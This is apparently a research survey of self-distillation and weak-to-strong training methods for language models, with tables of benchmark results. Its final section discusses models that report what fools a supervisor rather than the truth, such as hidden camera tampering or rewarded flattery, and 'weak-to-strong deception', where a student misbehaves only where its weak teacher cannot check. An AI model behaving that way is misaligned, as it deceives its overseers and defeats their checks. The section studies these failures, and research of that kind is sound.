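| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
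| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

The control, whose teacher saw no privileged information, achieved more than half of the largest gain. Showing the teacher the polished solution added 1.30 points to the control's gain (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. Showing the teacher more of the solution didn't reliably help either. On the three competitions, students whose teacher saw the complete reasoning gained an average of 2.3 points after 50 steps, compared with 4.1 for the control.

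The student can learn something in the control because thinking mode changes the teacher's predictions. The gains were largest on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on the thinking teacher's scores makes it easier for the model to use ability it already has.

Privileged information had a clearer effect on another model, SmolLM3-3B. With the complete reasoning, the student scored 2.0 points higher than the control after 50 steps. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students were worse than the original model, though the decline was smaller with the complete reasoning.

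The type of response the student wrote in training mattered more. In both model families, training with the same privileged information improved students when they wrote short, direct responses but made them worse when they wrote long responses in thinking mode. The training loss applied only to the first 1,024 tokens, so it covered a smaller share of the long responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the thinking mode, the length or the partial coverage caused the decline.

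### Solutions to the wrong problem

If the teacher's knowledge of the answer matters little, showing it a solution to a different problem might work just as well. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* using Qwen3-4B, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. Each trained student in the table comes from a single training run.

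| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Student's accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| Correct answer only | 18.7% |
| Correct solution | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% |

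The teacher's extra text matters, but it doesn't have to contain the answer or even be correct. With Qwen3-8B, solutions to other problems worked better than correct solutions to the problem at hand (55.8% against 45.0%).

The control did so badly here because the teacher and student were in the same mode and saw the same problem. Their predictions should have been almost identical at first, leaving the student nothing useful to learn. Clipping may have amplified tiny differences between their predictions and caused the collapse.

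*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports similar results with Qwen3-8B. With a teacher that answered directly, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher was given correct solutions and to 67.6% when it was given solutions to other problems. With a teacher in thinking mode, accuracy rose to 59.4% with the correct solution and 60.3% without a solution.

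Showing a thinking teacher the correct solution helped the two smaller Qwen3 models on some mathematics competitions, but not on science. Zhang and colleagues also found that replacing a problem's solution or key steps with another problem's lowered accuracy by about two points, though each result comes from one training run.

### Moving away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, argue that OPSD can work by pushing the student away from its teacher. They kept thinking mode off throughout. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the informed teacher exactly, without clipping, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% and its average response shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. The 4B and 8B models showed similar trends.

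With clipping, accuracy rose, but so did the KL divergence between teacher and student. Qwen3-8B improved from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its responses grew from 5,800 tokens to about 13,200.

The "So" and "Wait" example shows how clipping can reverse the direction of training. "So" adds 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.29 to the loss. If the cap is lower than this, the term becomes a constant, and making "So" more likely no longer reduces the loss. The term for "Wait" is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) = −0.09, which clipping doesn't change. Training can then reduce the loss only by making "Wait" more likely, even though the teacher gives "Wait" a lower probability than the student does.

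He and colleagues prove that, at each step, clipping is equivalent to training towards a different target:

target = teacher's probability (zero for clipped tokens) + C × student's probability

C is the total probability that the teacher gives to clipped tokens. The table applies this formula to a student that gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30.

| Teacher's probability for "Wait" | Target without clipping | Target with a cap of 0.05 | Target with a cap of 10⁻⁷ |
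|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

A cap of 0.05 reverses only the large disagreement, while a cap of 10⁻⁷ reverses both. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 and He and colleagues used 10⁻⁷, although both groups attribute their clipping to Zhao and colleagues, who didn't tune the cap. Shrestha and Tessier used 10⁻⁷ with direct teachers and 0.06 with thinking teachers.

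He and colleagues tested the idea directly by training students towards a target proportional to p × (p/q)ⁿ, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. In the example, this raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.78 with n = 1 and to 0.35 with n = 0.1. With n = 1, accuracy first rose, but responses kept growing until they all hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero. Training worked better with n = 0.1.

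The next table shows their results on AIME 2024. The last column gives the accuracy Zhao and colleagues measured for the original models in thinking mode, with slightly different sampling settings.

| Model | Original, thinking off | Clipped OPSD, thinking off | Moving away, thinking off | Original, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 18.3% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 27.5% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
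| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 48.5% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

Moving the students away from the teacher gave very large gains, but every student still scored below its original model run in thinking mode. The method may therefore mainly restore long reasoning that a user could get by turning that mode on.

Irrelevant solutions worked at least as well. With n = 1, moving away from a teacher that saw another problem's solution gave 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% for the three models after 30 steps. The best results with the correct solution and the same n were 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9%.

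AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and He and colleagues used one training seed. These limits make the 5-point drop under exact matching uncertain, but they can't plausibly explain gains of 27 to 47 points. Moving away also beat both the original model and clipped OPSD on all seven benchmarks at every model size.

It is less certain that other versions of OPSD work the same way. Shrestha and Tessier measured how their students' predictions changed when training used a direct teacher and a cap of 10⁻⁷. The 4B student's predictions moved in the same direction as the teacher's did when it was shown the solution, but those of the 8B and 1.7B students moved against that direction or hardly along it.

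Longer responses alone are also not enough to improve accuracy much. When the teacher saw only an answer that matched the student's own, moving away from it lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's responses from 3,900 tokens to nearly 33,000 but raised accuracy only from 14.8% to 16.3%.

### Does an informed teacher discourage checking?

Because of the imitation gap, the student of an informed teacher may learn to check its work less. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in five models that reason at length. After OPSD with thinking mode on, all five scored 0.8 to 6.4 points lower on the three competitions. With thinking mode off during training, Qwen3-4B's score hardly changed (59.0% against 59.1%).

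The losses appeared mainly when models were allowed long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, OPSD students did as well as the original models or better, but they did worse at 32,000 to 38,000. Short training responses can't fully explain the losses, because a larger teacher that wasn't shown the solution improved Qwen3-1.7B under the same training limit.

| Teacher of Qwen3-1.7B | Sees the solution? | Student's average accuracy |
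|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

He and colleagues saw the same effect with thinking mode off. A stronger 4B teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on seven benchmarks from 35.6% to 53.6%, but only to 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solution.

Kaur and colleagues compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to individual words. In one response that reached the correct answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the informed 8B teacher, students wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85 before training. When the same teacher was not shown the solution, the rate after training was almost unchanged, at 3.79.

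According to Kaur and colleagues, concurrent work by Kim and colleagues found that richer privileged information made reasoning shorter and more confident. This can help on problems like those in training but hurts on unfamiliar ones.

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that less checking caused the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that informed teachers also discouraged words such as "wait" and "check" in short, direct responses, where training improved the student. When the researchers removed the loss at those words, students used them about as often as before and were no more accurate. But they tested this only in training on short responses, so less checking could still explain the loss of accuracy in training on long ones.

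### Proposed repairs

Most repairs limit what the teacher sees or where its feedback applies:

- Kaur and colleagues showed the teacher only the final answer. This did less damage to long reasoning than a full solution, but it also gave smaller gains on short responses.
- *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the teacher a corrective idea and distils only from the first wrong sentence onwards, which leaves the correct part of a response alone.
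- *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier to choose which of the student's responses receive the teacher's feedback.
- Purified OPSD, as Ichihara and colleagues describe it, uses another teacher that sees only the solution to identify and suppress the part of the signal that depends on having it.

Developers should compare a repair with ordinary OPSD after the same number of training steps. When Zhang and colleagues applied the loss to more of each long response, accuracy seemed to rise by about four points. But they had stopped those runs at step 25 and the ordinary run at step 50. When both were compared at step 25, the difference was less than one point.

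### Which results depend on the setup?

In mathematics, the studies largely agree that most of the gain doesn't require the correct solution. They also agree that a full solution can make a teacher worse for a student that already reasons at length. Whether OPSD improves on the original model depends on the loss and on how both models respond during training.

| Study | Student in training | Teacher | Loss | Thinking mode in tests | Accuracy in mathematics |
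|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | direct | thinking | cap of 0.05 | on | rises |
| Zhang and colleagues | thinking | thinking | cap of 0.05 | on | falls |
| Kaur and colleagues | thinking | thinking | Jensen–Shannon divergence (a relative of KL) | on | falls |
| Shrestha and Tessier | direct | thinking | cap of 0.06 | off | rises |
| Shrestha and Tessier | direct | direct | cap of 10⁻⁷ | off | rises |
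| He and colleagues | direct | direct | no cap | off | falls |
| He and colleagues | direct | direct | cap of 10⁻⁷ | off | rises |

One explanation fits all of these rows. A teacher in thinking mode pushes a student that answers directly toward more reasoning, and a very small cap can do the same by reversing the teacher's signal. A visible solution pushes the student toward less reasoning, and this effect dominates when the other two factors are absent. No study has varied all three factors together, and nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters.

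The tool-use results of Penaloza and colleagues may differ because the models had more to learn. Qwen3-8B initially completed only 3.4% of the retail tasks, so a record of a successful model's actions could show it steps that it would rarely have found alone. Penaloza and colleagues compared their methods with reinforcement learning that used no privileged information, so their results don't show whether a record from an unrelated task would have helped as much.

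## Why can the difference between two weak models teach more than either model?

Imitating a weaker model can make a student lose what it has learned. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with JustRL-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics. The researchers trained it by on-policy distillation, using its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to that checkpoint's level.

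This is unsurprising, because the student can copy its old checkpoint exactly. It is more surprising that another teacher, R1-Distill-7B, lowered the student to the same level, since this model belongs to the same family as the old checkpoint but scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the AIME 2024 competition of 28.5% for the old checkpoint, 51.3% for JustRL-1.5B and 56.7% for R1-Distill-7B.

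### When does imitation work?

Li and colleagues propose two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed, one of which is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. They measure compatibility by the share of most likely next tokens that the two models have in common. In a successful run, this overlap rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores, the one with more initial overlap produced the better student. Fine-tuning a student on the other teacher's responses before distillation also helped.

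The teacher must also have learned something that the student has not. R1-Distill-7B did not improve R1-Distill-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the same student closed more than 80% of the gap between the two models. A version of R1-Distill-7B with further reinforcement learning was also a much better teacher than the original.

The second condition is hard to check in advance, because Li and colleagues have no separate measure of new knowledge. They infer it from how the teacher was trained and whether distillation worked. Still, their results suggest that what a small teacher gained from reinforcement learning is the most useful thing for a student to learn from it.

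### Learning from the policy shift

A weak model's final probabilities mix what reinforcement learning taught it with limitations it had all along. Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint helps to separate the two. The difference is the policy shift, which can serve as a reward for each token:

reward = ln(p_after / p_before)

Suppose a solution can continue with a good step or a bad one, and reinforcement learning raises a weak model's probability for the good step from 0.1 to 0.3. The student's reward for each step is the log of the ratio of the weak model's new probability to its old one, which is ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for the good step and ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for the bad one. If the student already gives the good step a probability of 0.6, imitating the trained weak model lowers it to 0.3, while training on this reward raises it.

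A KL penalty of strength β limits how far it moves from its starting point. The best new probabilities are then proportional to:

student's old probability × (p_after / p_before)^(1/β)

At β = 1, this gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the good step and 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.31 for the bad one. Dividing by their sum gives the good step a new probability of 1.8/2.11 = 0.85. At β = 2, that probability is 0.75.

Imitation and the policy shift are closely related. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that ordinary on-policy distillation maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty of equal weight. In ordinary distillation, the penalty keeps the student close to the model that supplies p_before, which gives 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the example, while policy-shift methods keep the student close to its own starting point.

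### Does the shift carry the weak model's limits?

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) object in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that a policy shift captures only the improvements the weak model achieved, and a stronger student might be capable of others.

In theory, the shift could contain more than that. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the log-ratio for a whole response equals the original reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. We could then use the two checkpoints to work out which responses deserve a reward, including ones the weak model rarely writes. I think the objection is right in practice, because real training stops well short of this optimum and a small model can't represent every improvement.

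The shift can even make a stronger student less likely to use a correct method. Suppose a shortcut is correct but too hard for the weak model to complete. Reinforcement learning may then lower the weak model's probability of trying it from 0.3 to 0.1. At β = 1, the same shift would lower a student's probability of trying it from 0.6 to 0.28, even if the student could have completed it.

### Direct-OPD

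Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, applies the reward to the student's own responses. At each position, the two weak checkpoints score the student's most probable tokens. Training adjusts β automatically because the best value differs between pairs of models.

They tested two pairs of weak checkpoints, JustRL-1.5B with its predecessor and QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B with its predecessor. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

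| Weak model after reinforcement learning | Its score | Student | Student before | Student after | Was the teacher weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 51.3% | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | no |
| JustRL | 51.3% | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | yes |
| JustRL | 51.3% | Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | yes |
| QuestA | 72.5% | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | no |
| QuestA | 72.5% | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3% | 61.2% | no |

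The largest gains came from teachers that scored higher than their students. Feng and colleagues say the QuestA pair isn't a strict test of weak teachers. The two rows with weaker teachers are still good evidence for the method, particularly because both students also improved on AIME 2025, by 8.3 and 3.2 points. Ordinary distillation from JustRL lowered R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to about 50%.

Direct-OPD also takes little compute if the weak checkpoints already exist, since a transfer takes about 4 hours on 8 GPUs (32 GPU-hours). Training the small model with reinforcement learning took about 5,100 GPU-hours, compared with about 10,200 for R1-Distill-7B, so a developer who has to train the small model first still saves about half the compute.

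The reward becomes less reliable in long responses. Students trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved further in the direction of the shift than those trained on up to 2,000, but scored lower (45.6% versus 48.8%). Li and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary distillation. When a teacher took over a student's solution after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 points more accurate than the student would have been. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points.

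### W2S-OPD

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* describes a similar method, W2S-OPD, which also works with other pairs of weak models. It builds an artificial teacher by adding the difference between the weak models' raw scores for each token to those of the original student:

teacher's scores = student's original scores + a × (better weak model's scores − worse weak model's scores)

For a single token, this gives the same target as the formula above, with a = 1/β, so the main differences from Direct-OPD are the choice of models and the training details.

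The student was Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. It initially averaged 17.0% on four mathematics competitions and 57.6% on three coding benchmarks.

| Better weak model | Worse weak model | Better model's mathematics score | Student's mathematics score after | Student's coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 4B before it | 48.8% | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 14.9% | 23.0% | 58.8% |
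| 4B with a correct hint | 4B with a wrong hint | 14.9% without a hint | 18.4% | 58.7% |

The first teacher is smaller than the student but scored almost three times as high in mathematics. Ordinary distillation from this teacher alone raised the student's score to 46.5%, so using the difference between the two weak models added only 5.3 of the 34.8 points gained.

The other two pairs are the real test of weak teachers, and they gained 6.0 and 1.4 points in mathematics. Nearly half of the 6-point gain comes from one of the four competitions. The hints also require a reference solution to each problem, which is a form of clean label.

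Some of these gains may come only from restoring long reasoning, as in the experiments on moving away from an informed teacher. The best W2S-OPD student scored 68.9% on AIME 2024, below the 75.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the original Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. This explanation is less likely for Direct-OPD's results with weaker teachers, because R1-Distill-7B already reasons at length and Qwen3-4B started close to its thinking-mode score.

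The paper contains little evidence that ordinary distillation damages other abilities. After training on mathematics, the distilled student's instruction-following score fell by only 0.4 points, and its score on science questions rose from 38.9% to 54.4%.

### On-policy reverse distillation

Park and colleagues' method, on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), uses the policy shift only to speed up the student's own reinforcement learning. An automatic grader checks the student's answers, and the resulting gradient g gives the direction in which training would change the student's scores for the next token. OPRD amplifies the part of g that lies along the weak model's shift:

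new gradient = g + λ × (g · d) × d

Here d is the unit vector in the direction of the shift, and λ is normally 0.5. Suppose d is (1, 0). If g is (2, 1), the new gradient is (3, 1), so the student moves faster in the weak model's direction. If g is (−2, 1), the new gradient is (−3, 1), so the student moves away from that direction faster. When g is zero, the new gradient is also zero, so the weak model can't pull the student away from a solution that the grader's feedback supports.

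This largely answers the objection about the weak model's limits, but it requires a grader with access to the correct answers. OPRD is better described as reinforcement learning with a weak guide than as learning from weak supervision.

In the table, scores after training are averages over five checkpoints, so they reward fast learning as well as good final results.

| Task | Teacher | Student before | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary distillation | OPRD |
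|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4B teaches 8B) | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic and number puzzles (4B teaches 8B) | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
| Code (8B teaches 14B) | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use (3B teaches 7B) | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

OPRD beat reinforcement learning and distillation on all four kinds of task. But every teacher had already been trained on the task with reinforcement learning and scored far above the untrained student. These experiments show that a small, trained model can speed up the training of a larger one, but not that a model can learn from a teacher worse than itself.

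A shift can also include changes unrelated to ability. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the weak model learned to write much shorter responses early in its training. OPRD amplified this change, and the student's accuracy stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues took p_before from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening had happened, accuracy reached 89.5%.

### Conflicting comparisons

Two groups have compared Direct-OPD with ordinary distillation and got opposite results. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Waypoint-OPD* that Direct-OPD was better, while Park and colleagues found that it was worse. Both groups used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion, but their tasks differed.

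| | Park and colleagues (three tasks) | Hou and colleagues (seven competitions) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.0% | 56.1% |
| Student before | 13.2% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary distillation | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8% | 54.0% |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2% | – |
| Waypoint-OPD | – | 56.1% |
| OPRD | 60.8% | – |

Training settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD have the same target for each token, yet they differ by 11 points in Park and colleagues' test, which used the settings from the original papers. Hou and colleagues also found that Direct-OPD beat ordinary distillation, by 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter student and by 4.7 points with a 30-billion-parameter student. Each group's own method scored highest in its comparison, and OPRD had a grader's feedback that Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD lacked. In both experiments, the teacher again scored far higher than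 the student did before this training.

Waypoint-OPD adds a checkpoint from the middle of the weak model's training. If the probability of a step goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, the early and late changes agree. If it goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.3, they conflict, although the overall shift, ln(0.3/0.1), is the same. Waypoint-OPD gives the shift less weight where the two changes agree only partly, and ignores it where they conflict. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, this raised mathematics averages by 1.6 to 2.2 points over Direct-OPD.

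### Preference pairs from weak models

Pairs of written answers can provide a similar signal. Preference tuning trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can improve a model even when both answers are worse than its own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

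They demonstrated this with a model that put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in each response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Preference tuning on pairs that favored a response with three headings over one with two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. The difference between two examples shows which way to change but not how far, which is one reason policy-shift methods need a penalty.

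In a more practical test, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of answers from small models. Before this training, it averaged 57.2% on 11 benchmarks. In each pair, they labeled the larger model's answer as preferred without checking whether it was better.

| Chosen over rejected | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5% | 63.4% |
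| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8% | 59.3% |
| Tülu 3's original data, from much stronger models | – | 63.0% |

Training on the best pair matched training on data from far stronger models, but the better teacher in that pair was as good as the student on average. The clearly weaker Qwen pair improved the student by 2.1 points. A difference in quality isn't always enough. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because training made both answers less likely, although both were much better than the student's own.

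They also prove a version of their hypothesis for simple linear classifiers. Each training step adds the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's weights (scaled to the same length) to the student's. Suppose only one feature of a photograph is useful for identifying cars, and both teachers also rely on colour:

| Model | Useful feature | Colour | Irrelevant feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
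| Better teacher | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 70% |
| Worse teacher | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 60% |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0 | −0.52 | – |

The teachers' shared reliance on colour cancels out, so the student doesn't learn it. If the student starts at 79.5% accuracy, with a mistake that neither teacher makes, training can raise its accuracy to 80.8%. Four times as much training lowers it to 77.4%, because the student also learns the negative weight on the irrelevant feature.

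This cancellation may be an advantage over imitation when a teacher has a blind spot, but it works only for mistakes that both weak models make equally. If the better model relied on colour more than the worse one, the difference would teach the student to rely on it too. The proof also requires that the difference between the teachers doesn't reinforce the student's own mistakes too strongly. That condition is likely to hold if their errors are random and there are many features, but less likely if all three models learned from similar data.

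### Weak models as critics

A weak model can also comment on a stronger model's answer without solving the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. With Phi-4-14B as the strong model and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

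The critic may not account for all of the gain on IFEval, because the experiment didn't test how much the strong model improves when it revises its answer without a critique. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned correct answers into wrong ones, at least one of 16 revised answers was still correct 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% without any revision. On the science questions, the same kind of critique cancelled the benefit of revising (83.3% against 83.8%).

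They then trained the strong model to answer as if it had seen the critique, which is OPSD with a critique in place of the solution. The average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller strong model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% at its best checkpoint but was at 39.3% by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues trained only on critiques that led to a correct revised answer. They therefore show that a weak critic can help when something else can check the revised answer, but not that the critic could replace that check.

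## Do honesty and safety survive training by a weaker supervisor?

Students trained by weaker models are often more robust than their teachers, but they inherit unfairness and leak more of their training text. There is less evidence on honesty. Some students do worse exactly where their supervisor can't check them, but no experiment shows that they do so on purpose. Most of these results come from models far smaller than today's.

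### The truth or the supervisor's opinion

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to make a model report what it knows when its supervisor can't check. In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens. The model may contain the information that someone tampered with the cameras, but a supervisor who sees only the video would approve.

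Suppose developers train the model to answer questions about what really happened, with the supervisor's own answers as labels. It could learn either of two rules:

- **Direct translator:** report what the model's internal information implies.
- **Human simulator:** report what the supervisor would conclude from the video.

If the supervisor labels 1,000 videos correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit every label, and which one the student learns depends on its inductive bias. If 30 of the videos fool the supervisor, the direct translator fails to match 30 labels, while the human simulator still matches them all. As with other consistent mistakes, more labels don't help. Similarly, if a supervisor consistently rewards flattery, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that predicts many of the labels.

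Honesty could survive training by a weaker supervisor because a capable student may already represent the intended behaviour after pretraining, so the labels only have to elicit it. "Tell the truth" may then be a simpler rule to learn than a detailed model of what fools the supervisor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. It also cites Burns and colleagues' finding that extra training on unlabelled text helped, possibly by making the right concept easier to elicit.

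The hopeful case depends on the truth being simpler for the student to report, which it may not be. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward answers that are hard to predict, on the theory that a human simulator's answers vary too little. But a human simulator could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary as much as true ones without being true.

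### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether four properties pass from a 14-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student:

- **Fairness:** when predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, the model should give that answer equally often for men and women.
- **Robustness to style:** it should still recognize the sentiment of a sentence after someone rewrites it, for example in Shakespearean English.
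- **Adversarial robustness:** it should withstand small changes to a text that someone has designed to cause mistakes.
- **Privacy:** when given the start of an email from its training data, it should not be able to complete it.

The experiments compared ordinary weak-to-strong training with two variants, one in which only the teacher had special training for the property and one in which both models did. The table compares each student with its own teacher.

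| Property | Ordinary training | Special training for teacher | Special training for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | about equal | about equal, and both fairer than before | student better |
| Robustness to style | student better | student better (75% against 72%) | student better |
| Adversarial robustness | student better | student no better than teacher (78%) | student better |
| Privacy (share of email text reproduced) | student worse (45% against 18%) | student worse (44% against 14%) | student worse (26% against 14%) |

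Students clearly inherited their teachers' level of fairness. An unfair teacher produced an equally unfair student, and a fairer teacher produced a fairer one. Robustness to changes in style improved in every variant, even without training for it. Students were also more adversarially robust than an ordinary teacher, but without special training they could not match a teacher that had it.

In the last column, the student learned the property directly, so those results are weaker evidence about teachers than they seem. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested no variant in which only the student had special training, so we can't tell whether the teacher's training contributed anything. The improvement in adversarial robustness also disappeared with a 70-million-parameter teacher, even when both models had special training.

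The student neither inherits the teacher's privacy protection nor improves on it. The special training limits how much a model can reveal about its own training data, so the teacher's protection doesn't cover the different emails the student trained on. Larger models also memorize more, and the large model leaked more than the small teacher when it trained on clean labels too.

### Spurious correlations

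The rule that green vehicles are garbage trucks relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold in general. Similarly, a classifier may learn to recognize cows by pasture and camels by desert, and then fail on photographs with unusual backgrounds.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* separates the case where this minority is too small in the labelled photographs that train the teacher from the case where it is too small in the unlabelled ones that the teacher labels for the student. In its theory, the student gains most when the minority's share is about the same in both sets, and the extra error grows with the square of the difference between the two shares. This square is 0.2025 for shares of 5% and 50%, and 0.0225, a ninth as large, for shares of 5% and 20%.

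A regression is most precise near the average of its training data. A student that represents the groups differently from its teacher learns roughly what the teacher predicts for the average photograph in the student's own set. If that average is far from the teacher's, the student learns from the teacher's least reliable predictions. The theory assumes that the teacher could represent the truth and errs only because of noise in its labels, so it doesn't cover a teacher that can't tell animals from backgrounds. It also leaves out the extra spread from mixing two groups, which would weaken this effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

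The experiments used ten pairs of pretrained image models on four datasets, including photographs of birds on land or water and of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. The researchers kept each teacher fixed and raised the minority group's share of the student's photographs.

| Teacher's labelled photographs | Student's gain in average accuracy | Student's gain on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | rose in 36 of 40 cases | rose in 29 of 30 cases |
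| Few or no minority examples | fell in 32 of 40 cases | fell in 22 of 30 cases |

(One dataset has no clearly defined worst group.) Surprisingly, the second row shows that a balanced set of photographs, which a developer worried about bias might collect, usually makes the student worse if a biased teacher labels them. With equally unbalanced photographs, students beat their biased teachers on average on all four datasets.

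The researchers' repair is to train the student a second time, with two changes. First, the student keeps only the photographs on which it is most confident. Second, it uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that limits the penalty for rejecting one of the teacher's labels:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss is only 1.4 at q = 0.7. A single probable mistake by the teacher therefore has much less influence on the student.

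The repair raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Accuracy on the worst group rose by between 3.6% and 32%, relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. On the bird photographs, the repair also worked better than Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. When the teacher was biased and the student's photographs were balanced, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. Dropping the rest gave the student's photographs a mix of groups closer to the teacher's, in line with the theory's recommendation.

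The method doesn't require group labels, but it does have settings to choose. The researchers tried up to 14 combinations and took their validation data from a balanced set, which a developer with biased data may not have.

### Misbehaving where the teacher is ignorant

A student might behave well only where its supervisor can check. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. They looked for it in students that learned from a weak teacher which of two responses was more harmless, while a second goal conflicted with harmlessness.

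In one version, the loss directly rewarded the student for harmful choices whenever it already leaned towards one. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons that favoured the more helpful response. Yang and colleagues then calculated a deception score:

1. Find the test cases that the student gets right without the second goal and wrong with it.
2. Count a case as "known" to a model if the model, after training on clean labels, gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75.
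3. The score is the share of the cases in step 1 that are known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

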